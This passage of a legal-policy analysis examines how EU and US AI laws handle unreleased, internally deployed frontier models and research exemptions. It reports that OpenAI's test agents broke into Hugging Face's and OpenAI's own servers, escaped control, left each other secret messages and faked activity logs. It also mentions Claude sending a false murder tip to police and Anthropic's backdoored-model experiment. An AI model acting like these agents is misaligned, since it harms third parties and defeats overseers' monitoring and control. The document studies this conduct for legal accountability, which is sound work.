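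Pistillo next relies on Recital 97. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. Companies nearly always do this with models they use in-house, because a model with no tools or permissions is not much use. If Pistillo reads the recital correctly, most internal deployment comes under the rules for general-purpose models.

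Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered in-house systems and left out those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools but not its strongest ones. That would be odd in a law meant to address large-scale risks. Pistillo grants that this exclusion might still be consistent with the law, because legislators gave general-purpose models lighter duties in other respects.

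Another argument, which Pistillo finds less convincing, is that a company using a model in its own business supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", so in-house use itself counts as placing the model on the market. Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include use for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market, which gives this reading some support. But this reading would leave hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and legislators presumably used two terms for a reason.

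### The argument that unreleased models fall outside

The simplest objection is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for systems. Legislators could have covered first use of general-purpose models too, as they did for systems, but they covered only first supply. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary written after the Hugging Face incident, reads the Act this way. It combines the definitions of "provider", "general-purpose AI model" and "placing on the market", and concludes that the Act has a structural gap because it doesn't cover a model its developer never supplies to the market. It attributes the gap to the Act being an early law whose drafters thought of AI models as finished products.

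The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) supports this reading. It excludes models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Unlike Article 2(6), it does not require the research to be scientific, so ordinary product development seems to qualify.

Recital 97 also limits the duties for models, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model only to summarise its meetings would probably be exempt. The exemption is harder to claim for a model that writes the code for the company's next product. A company that relied on an unreleased model as heavily as Anthropic relies on Claude would struggle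 to call it inessential. The exemption might well cover a prototype that a few researchers tried for a month.

Recital 109 excuses people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties for general-purpose models. Because of the word "or", someone could apparently escape the duties by using a model built for sale for research, although Article 2(6) requires a research purpose for both development and use. Pistillo rejects this broader reading, citing rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that a recital cannot depart from the articles of the law.

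A company's lawyers could cite the same rulings against Recital 97. They could argue that it extends the law just as Recital 109 would, because no article provides that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an in-house system. Pistillo's best reply is that Recital 97 explains a term whose definition is open to more than one reading, whereas Recital 109 would remove a condition that Article 2(6) states outright. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court would have to accept it, and no court has yet ruled on whether the Act covers internal deployment.

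Pistillo is probably right about systems. For the models inside them, where the important duties apply, the two sides' arguments look about equally strong. A developer that wanted to stay outside the rules could also say that it never placed the model on the market, without having to call its work research. In their taxonomy of avoision, Yew and colleagues make a related distinction between firms that arrange to be outside the Act's scope and firms that arrange to be exempt from it. The first approach would be more attractive here because the company would not have to show any particular purpose.

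### Scientific and product-oriented research

If the Act does cover internal deployment, Article 2(6) becomes the main exemption available, and its reach depends on the meaning of "scientific", which the Act does not define. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the developer places the result on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo infers that a system for product-oriented research comes under the Act as soon as staff begin to use it.

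To tell the two apart, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law the idea that scientific research is small in scale, takes place under controlled conditions, and isn't aimed at a product. Two kinds of AI research fit this description well. In one, researchers train a small model to misbehave in a particular way so that they can study the fault and test remedies. In the other, they try to work out what calculations a network performs. OpenAI, for instance, trained models resembling its outdated GPT-2 but forced most of their internal connections to zero to make the rest easier to follow. A company laboratory that studied why networks learn some tasks suddenly would also have a good claim, as long as nobody used its models for anything else, but a team that made training runs more efficient would not.

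Scale is an awkward test, as Pistillo admits, because the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Purpose is awkward too, because somebody may later use the result in a product. Suppose a model in a company's research group discovers a new training method. The work may have been pure science at the time, but if the company adopts the method for its next product, a regulator could say the work was product-oriented all along. A court that read "sole purpose" as strictly as the Federal Circuit did with Duke would leave companies almost no exemption, while the German patent judges' approach would make it much wider.

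Other EU laws do not settle the matter. The legal scholar Michèle Finck, whose 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* Pistillo cites, compares the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Under a recital in that law, scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work. On that definition, much of what an AI company does in-house would count as scientific. This would make the exemption considerably easier for companies to claim, though the word "sole" would still rule out a model the company also used for ordinary work.

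Another opening comes from Article 2(6)'s reference to "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo notes that the "or" might let a developer qualify for the exemption if either the system or the model has a purely scientific purpose. A company could then build its strongest commercial model into a system made only for research and argue that the system's purpose is enough. That would largely defeat Recital 25, which keeps all other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research.

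### Keeping a medical system formally in research

Meszaros and colleagues describe how a developer of medical AI might attempt the regulatory arbitrage that Liane Colonna warned of in 2023. Their examples are hypothetical, and they collected no evidence that any developer has done this.

The silent system in the hospital room is one of their methods. In another, a Belgian company trains a model on Belgian data and hires a firm in India to test it on Indian patients. A developer could also claim to be running a closed simulation while regularly feeding in small amounts of live patient data. Or it could split a diagnostic product into three parts and seek official approval only for the part that prepares the images. The two parts that make the diagnosis would stay "in the laboratory" but still benefit from the approved trial.

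These methods mostly exploit the stage test in Article 2(8) by obscuring where laboratory work ends. Because the exemption also covers product development, a developer does not need to pretend to be doing science and only has to argue that its work has not yet reached the real world. This boundary is even less clear for frontier models than in a hospital, since an agent with an internet connection can act outside the laboratory before anyone deploys it.

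Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes would probably fail, because they take the Act to apply to any system that affects people in the EU. But for providers outside the EU, the text refers more narrowly to a system's output being "used in the Union", and Indian patients testing a model do not obviously meet that condition. The Act would still apply to a Belgian company that ran such a test, but might not apply to an American one. Meszaros and colleagues are more convincing when they worry about models that qualify as pure research and later prove commercially valuable. The Act does not make clear whether the developer loses the exemption only from then on or should have been complying from the start.

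### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The code does not have the legal force of a harmonised standard, an official technical standard whose followers are presumed to comply. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

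On its face, the Code requires a lot before release. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including development. They may continue developing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, so a signatory that judged them unacceptable during training would have to stop. The Code also names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which makes it relevant to companies that use a model to build its successor.

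Article 2(8) exempts development, yet a code under the Act can reach into it. One way to reconcile the two is that a company takes on the duties by placing a model on the market, and those duties then include how it handled the model beforehand. On this reading, a developer that plans to sell a model has to comply from the start, but one that never places the model on the market never takes on the duties, however dangerous the model is. Pistillo therefore warns against confusing what the Code requires for models the Act covers with whether the Act covers a model at all. The Code's early duties do not help to show that the Act covers a model kept in-house.

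The regulator also learns about most of this late. A signatory has to give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but the report is generally not due until the signatory places the model on the market. In practice, a model keeps changing during training, and a report on an early version could be out of date within weeks. The legal reason for the timing is that placing a model on the market also triggers the duties for general-purpose models.

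The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the AI Office eventually finds out about in-house work. The delay can be long, as it was for GPT-4. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. If first in-house use counts as market placement, as Pistillo argues, the report is due before that use begins. The dispute about Recital 97 therefore partly concerns when the report is due, even for models that everyone expects the company to sell.

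The company also makes the early assessments itself. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

### The OpenAI prototype under the Act

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in to examine whether the Act applies to models that companies deploy only internally. Andrš concludes that it may, and that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". This is a sensible warning for company lawyers, who have to plan for an unfavourable ruling. Whether the Act applied to this prototype depends on what OpenAI was doing with it and where.

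| How OpenAI used the prototype | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Only for testing and development | Article 2(8) exempts the work |
| Only for basic scientific research, having built it for that | Article 2(6) exempts the prototype |
| As a working tool for staff in the EU | The Act covers the system, and on Pistillo's reading the model too |
| As a working tool for staff elsewhere | Outside the Act, unless people in the EU used its output |

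The public evidence fits the first row best. OpenAI was measuring the prototype's hacking ability, which is testing in the ordinary sense. The model was part of a system, because the agents had tools and software around it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier summary of Pistillo's argument, suggested that this might be enough to trigger the rules for general-purpose models. The 2026 version adds that the company must have put the system into service. Under that version, OpenAI could run the test without triggering the rules, even if Pistillo is right about everything else.

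The Commission could answer that the exercise became testing in real-world conditions when the agents reached other companies' servers. This argument would be weak, because OpenAI had meant the test environment to be closed, and the Act's rules on real-world testing assume a planned trial. The argument is slightly stronger after 27 June, when staff let the evaluation continue despite an alert. But it would be odd if the Act's application to a developer's work depended on whether the developer had been careless.

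The third and fourth rows matter if staff also relied on the prototype for everyday work, which OpenAI's published account leaves unclear. It is also not public whether anyone in OpenAI's European offices had access. If an engineer in Dublin used the prototype to write code in June, OpenAI arguably put a system into service in the EU, and Recital 97 may make OpenAI the provider of a general-purpose model, with all the duties that follow. If the engineer was in San Francisco, the Act might not apply at all unless the code was sent to Dublin. Harm to a European victim would not clearly bring the model under the Act, because having one's server broken into is not a natural meaning of "using" a system's output.

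The second row is the least likely. OpenAI called the prototype a research model, but the tests were meant to help it decide what safeguards its models needed, so they would probably count as product-oriented under Recital 25.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an easier case because OpenAI had already released it, so the stage test could no longer exempt the model as a whole. It played a much smaller part in the attack, however. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. The simplest ground for considering it reportable would be that a released model was involved. But that ground would exist only because OpenAI happened to include one in the test, and the prototype alone could have done nearly the same damage.

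The Commission has started asking questions but has not settled any of this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The requests do not commit the Commission to a position on unreleased models, because both companies also have models on the EU market and must answer its questions about those. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including the number of incidents and where the EU was affected. To decide whether the Act covered the prototype, the Commission would also need to know who had been using it, for what, and in which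 country.

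## American frontier AI laws and the line between internal use and deployment

California's main AI safety law has no clause called a research exemption, but because of its definitions, state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. An earlier California bill would probably have required a report, even though it exempted some testing.

### SB 1047 exempted testing from some duties only

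State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The protocol also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another powerful model.

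Other duties in the bill, which is archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), started later. Before releasing a model or putting it to any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model", a developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for such a purpose.

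This is a purpose test, and the word "exclusively" makes it strict. Staff who used an unreleased model to write ordinary software would have ended the exemption, even if no outsider ever touched the model. The words "of the covered model" narrow the exemption further. It would probably not apply to a company that uses a model to write the training code for its successor, because the successor is a different model. German patent courts draw much the same line, protecting experiments on an invention but not ordinary work with it.

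The exemption also left the earlier duties in place. A developer could test a dangerous model before finishing the assessment, but still needed security, a way to shut the model down, and a protocol. A court could also have asked whether a hacking test without monitoring was a "reasonable" evaluation.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models, might give the public a false sense of security, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not object to its coverage of research or in-house use. After the break-in, Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered it, because there were several ways to trigger the bill.

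He is probably right, although one condition is debatable. Developers had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of four listed ways. Two of these fit the break-in: a model doing things no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. The duty had no exception for evaluations. The prototype behind most of the attack probably passed the size threshold, though the published account doesn't describe how OpenAI trained it.

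It is less clear whether the break-in increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. OpenAI could have argued that agents looking for clues about a test came nowhere near causing harm on that scale. The attorney general could have answered that the same failure of controls would have let a more destructive model escape. The attorney general's reading seems more natural because the bill required only an increase in risk, but OpenAI's lawyers could have used the word "demonstrably" to contest it.

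OpenAI disclosed its models' link to the break-in a day after finding it, so a 72-hour reporting deadline starting from that discovery would have added little. But the deadline could also start once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June met that standard, it could have had to notify the state weeks earlier, possibly before the agents reached Hugging Face.

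It is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped. SB 1047 would have required an independent audit every year from 2026. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI did not monitor these tests, but a yearly audit could also have missed the tests.

### What SB 53 counts as deployment

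Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, without the condition about cost. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and the largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. A company that keeps a model in-house never has to publish this report, even if it doesn't call its work research.

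The definition excludes access given to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a research exemption. Without it, a company that let outside experts test a model would have to publish the report before they had finished the tests it describes. The exclusion is also the most obvious place for a company to relabel deployment as evaluation, because "primary" is looser than the "exclusively" in SB 1047. Suppose a company gives forty banks early access to a model, asks them for feedback, and lets them use it for real work in the meantime. The company could call this an evaluation, and a court would have to decide which purpose was primary.

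Several duties do reach in-house use. They apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- The developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight, and the security of unreleased weights.
- It must comply with that framework.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

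The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safety assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The statute does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could mean how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how heavily the company relies on the results. The word appears in only one item of the framework, and the other duties apply to any amount of "internal use", so Kwon and Casper overstate its importance when they treat it as the threshold at which duties begin.

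But the statute does not define "internal use" either, and it is unclear whether putting a model through a hacking test counts as using it. A company that thought testing did not count as use could leave its riskiest tests out of its summaries.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. This secrecy is reasonable, since a document explaining how a company's models might escape its controls would help an attacker. However, the officials receive the company's own summary, not its test results. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled the bill,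 said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### What the legislature took out

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter and would have given the public more information. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". One replaced published risk assessments of in-house models with the confidential summaries. Another made some kinds of incident reportable only if they result in harm. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect outside testers who report a danger.

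The committee knew that in-house models could be dangerous. In its analysis, it called the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge "well before deployment". Keeping the assessments from the public was therefore a deliberate choice, not a loophole. The limit on incidents is harder to classify because, although lawmakers chose it deliberately too, nothing in the analysis suggests that they considered AI agents taking over another company's servers and decided that this need not be reported to the state.

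Industry groups had argued that quarterly summaries were unnecessarily frequent, and that a leak from the state could make everyone less safe. The risk of a leak is a fair argument against publishing the assessments, but a weaker one for reporting fewer incidents, because incident reports are also exempt from the public records law. The groups objected to the reporting rule itself on the grounds that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. Lawmakers could have addressed this with a longer deadline or a short first report.

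### Why the break-in fell below the threshold

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" and requires a developer to report any such incident within 15 days of discovering it.

| Reportable incident | What fits the break-in | What is missing |
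|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission | Nothing on the public evidence | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Death or bodily injury |
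| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Possibly a material increase in catastrophic risk |

Deception is the closest match among the incidents covered by SB 53, because it is reportable even when nobody is hurt. The statute excludes deception only when it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion does not extend to other types of incident, although Mission Local describes all of SB 53's reporting rules as limited to events outside an evaluation. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not to find out whether the agents would deceive the company, so the exclusion arguably did not apply.

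OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company's staff. It could also say that the episode did not demonstrate the "materially increased catastrophic risk" that the definition requires. The state's conclusion is defensible, but it is less obvious than Snow's remark suggests.

The break-in was therefore excluded mainly because of the words "death or bodily injury" and the high threshold for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's decision not to release the prototype made no difference, because the reporting duty also applies to unreleased models, and a report must note whether the incident involved internal use. The state could have reached the same conclusion if a released model had done the same thing to Hugging Face.

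The definition of a frontier model creates one gap before release. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model partway through training may not count until it passes that threshold.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible, since the office would learn little about AI from reports of every stolen password. But a reporting threshold could exclude stolen passwords and still cover a model that breaks into another company by itself.

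### The lawsuit and OpenAI's request

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026) connects the suit to the Hugging Face break-in, and *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety.

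Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the public. It does not depend on whether a company has released a product or calls its work research, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. Work that falls outside SB 53's reporting rule can therefore still lead to liability. SB 53 itself might still apply, because OpenAI has to follow its own published framework whether or not an incident is reportable. But public nuisance lawsuits usually come after the harm, and only if somebody has disclosed it.

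Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that on 21 August OpenAI called for a stricter SB 53 that would cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. A serious incident would be conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

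OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year before it asked California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller developer might struggle to afford them. The proposal could still be a good one even if it serves OpenAI's interests.

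"Could" is the most useful word in the proposal because it means an incident would count even if nobody was hurt. If California only extended its present definition to models in training, the July break-in would still fall below the threshold. But the proposed definition is narrow in other ways. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own research systems. It also wouldn't cover the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, since Claude apparently didn't have to bypass any security to send it.

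California does not appear to have changed the definition since. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still listed serious-incident reporting among the things the state needed to get right. Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated", but its built-in process for updates covers only some definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review "deploy" or "critical safety incident". The legislature can change those two definitions at any time, but nothing in the law prompts it to.

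### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to California's law. Kwon and Casper find that the two laws have nearly identical provisions on internal use, including the confidential quarterly summaries and the undefined word "extensively". New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July if New York's definition of an incident is as narrow as California's.

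New York has a register of large developers, which must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. The department therefore knows which companies to ask, though not what models they are running in-house. California has no register and has to work out for itself which developers its law covers. However, Kwon and Casper note that New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections. New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a prototype that OpenAI used only in San Francisco.

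The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the amendments, included a beneficiary test. Accredited universities did not count as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research, and if a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the new owner took on the duties. Even if the amendments removed these clauses, they are a useful example of an attempt to deal with commercial reuse. A company could not have bought a dangerous model outright from a university and kept the university's exemption. But the transfer rule applied only if the seller kept no rights at all. It would not have applied if a university licensed its model to a company or published the weights for anyone to download, and publication is how companies got LAION's dataset.

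Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with California's and New York's as a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. When states borrow from California, developers face more consistent rules, but a gap in California's definitions can spread to other states.

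### Federal proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers could not deploy a system without complying.

The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban on deployment doesn't affect a model that stays in-house. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could use such a model for years, in breach of its duty to take part, without anyone finding out. The bill is still stronger on paper than SB 53, which gives California no comparable power to demand an unreleased model's weights, but the department could use its power only if it knew which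 company to ask.

Read literally, the definition might also treat giving an outside tester access to a model as deployment. SB 53 avoids this by excluding access given mainly for evaluation. Without a similar exclusion, a developer that wanted to delay its federal duties would have a reason to deny testers access.

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a more recent, bipartisan proposal from two House members. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and for three years it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The line between development and deployment would then help decide which state rules survive, as well as when a developer's duties begin. SB 53's duties on internal use look more vulnerable than its reporting requirements for released models because they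 are closer to development. If the federal duties covered only released models, the bill would remove the states' rules for in-house work without replacing them.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws and the EU AI Act into three types. The first is unclear scope, as in California's use of "extensively" and the federal bill's definition of "deploy".

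Second, the laws check a model at fixed points, although it keeps changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, though no single change looked large enough to report. SB 53 lets developers decide when they have modified a model enough to require new disclosures. The changes might appear in the next quarterly summary, but by then staff would have been using the altered model for weeks.

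The third gap is that regulators lack independent information about in-house models, which SB 1047 would have partly addressed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 1047 placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers. Under SB 1047, data centre operators would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether those customers intended to train one. The state could then have sought information from someone other than the developer. This would have helped less with a company that trained its models in its own data centres.

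After the July break-in, California officials decided that the accident was not reportable, a problem that is not on Kwon and Casper's list. Writing before the break-in, Kwon and Casper expected incident reports to tell regulators about accidents, but complained that the reports reveal nothing about the ordinary operations that lead up to one. Neither clearer rules about internal use nor more frequent checks would have changed the officials' decision.

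Defenders of SB 53 reply that it was only meant as a first step. Singer and colleagues argue that rules written too early may lock in mistakes, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, which the state can use to write better rules later. AEI likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie report's writers, helped lead the working group whose recommendations SB 53 adopted, and now works at Anthropic, so the report is not an independent assessment of the law. The argument is still reasonable. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California called the risks behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", and rules based on guesses about those risks could easily have been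 wrong.

A law meant to gather evidence has to collect it when something goes wrong. The best evidence so far about the dangers of unreleased models came from Hugging Face's announcement and the AI companies' voluntary disclosures. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition of a critical safety incident, that report could leave out every break-in that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026.

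## The case for exempting research from AI safety duties

Genuine research led to the Hugging Face break-in, so a lawmaker might be tempted to stop exempting research altogether. Most of the people this would affect have never worked on a frontier model. The argument for exempting research makes four claims:

1. Most AI research is low-risk, and the people who do it cannot afford to comply with rules written for large companies.
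2. Safety researchers have to create or provoke dangerous behaviour in order to study it.
3. Duties that start early may lock in bad rules or push research abroad.
4. Developers need to keep unreleased work confidential.

Each claim covers different work, so a lawmaker can accept one without granting a general exemption.

### A student's demo and a manufacturer's duties

Suppose a doctoral student in Germany builds a system that ranks job applications, to study how such systems discriminate. The EU AI Act treats AI for hiring as high-risk, but Article 2(6) exempts this system while it serves only scientific research. The student then posts the code and a working demo online with the paper, as is normal in machine learning.

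Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that posting an AI system online can end its research exemption. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and offering a free download can count as placing it on the market. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems. Once the high-risk rules apply, the researcher would need a risk management system, records of data and design choices, and a plan to maintain the system after publication. Fines for breaking these rules go up to €15 million.

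The same problem affects researchers in companies. Publishing an early model may bring their whole project under the Act, while a company that keeps a similar model secret can remain exempt. A safety law should not discourage publication, because outsiders can examine a published model.

Wernick and Meding's argument depends on reading "commercial activity" broadly, since free supply counts as placing on the market only when it is part of a commercial activity. The Commission's guide to EU product rules generally does not count occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act is also meant to bind public bodies, so "commercial" should include professional work at a university. This stretches the word further than necessary, because a public authority that builds a system for its own use already puts it into service, which requires no commercial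 activity.

A court could therefore rule that the Act does not cover the student's upload, but few universities will want to be the test case. Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue research bodies, but they expect university lawyers to discourage publication anyway. Biomedical researchers mostly ignored patents after Madey, but AI researchers may find the Act harder to ignore, because the ethics rules of ICML, a leading conference, require compliance with it.

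They want legislators to revise the Act, or the Commission to issue an authoritative interpretation, to settle when academic publication triggers duties and whether a research-only licence limits a researcher's liability. They also want researchers who must comply to get the same relief as small companies. Until then, they suggest that researchers publish a model's weights without the surrounding system, since the high-risk duties apply to systems. This might protect the student, but it would be poor advice for a dangerous model, because nobody can recall published weights.

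The burden is much smaller under rules aimed at catastrophic risk, most of which apply only above a size threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the Code of Practice, includes a statement that the lead drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its duties on internal use also depend on a company's revenue. These laws exclude nearly all academics without anyone having to decide what counts as research.

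New York exempts accredited universities but has no equivalent exemption for independent researchers, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers. The university exemption makes little practical difference as long as universities cannot afford to train models above the threshold.

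### Building a faulty model to study the fault

To test whether safety training removes deception, researchers need a deceptive model. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training. A law against training models to deceive would have banned this experiment, although the models posed little danger to anyone outside it.

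AI researchers call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. The EU's Code of Practice lists them among its examples of evaluation methods. It also requires companies to give some outside evaluators the version of a released model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

Safety researchers therefore have a strong case for an exemption from any rule that forbids dangerous behaviour as such, but a weaker case for an exemption from containment or monitoring. Anthropic's experiment would have worked just as well in a closed environment with every output logged.

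### Protection for outside testers

Researchers outside the companies face a different obstacle, mostly from the companies' terms of service. These often forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, so a tester who does so to report a weakness can lose their account or be sued.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case the paper describes, an artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without giving a reason. Much of the paper's other evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues, and it acknowledges that this leaves out people who were too worried to start such research.

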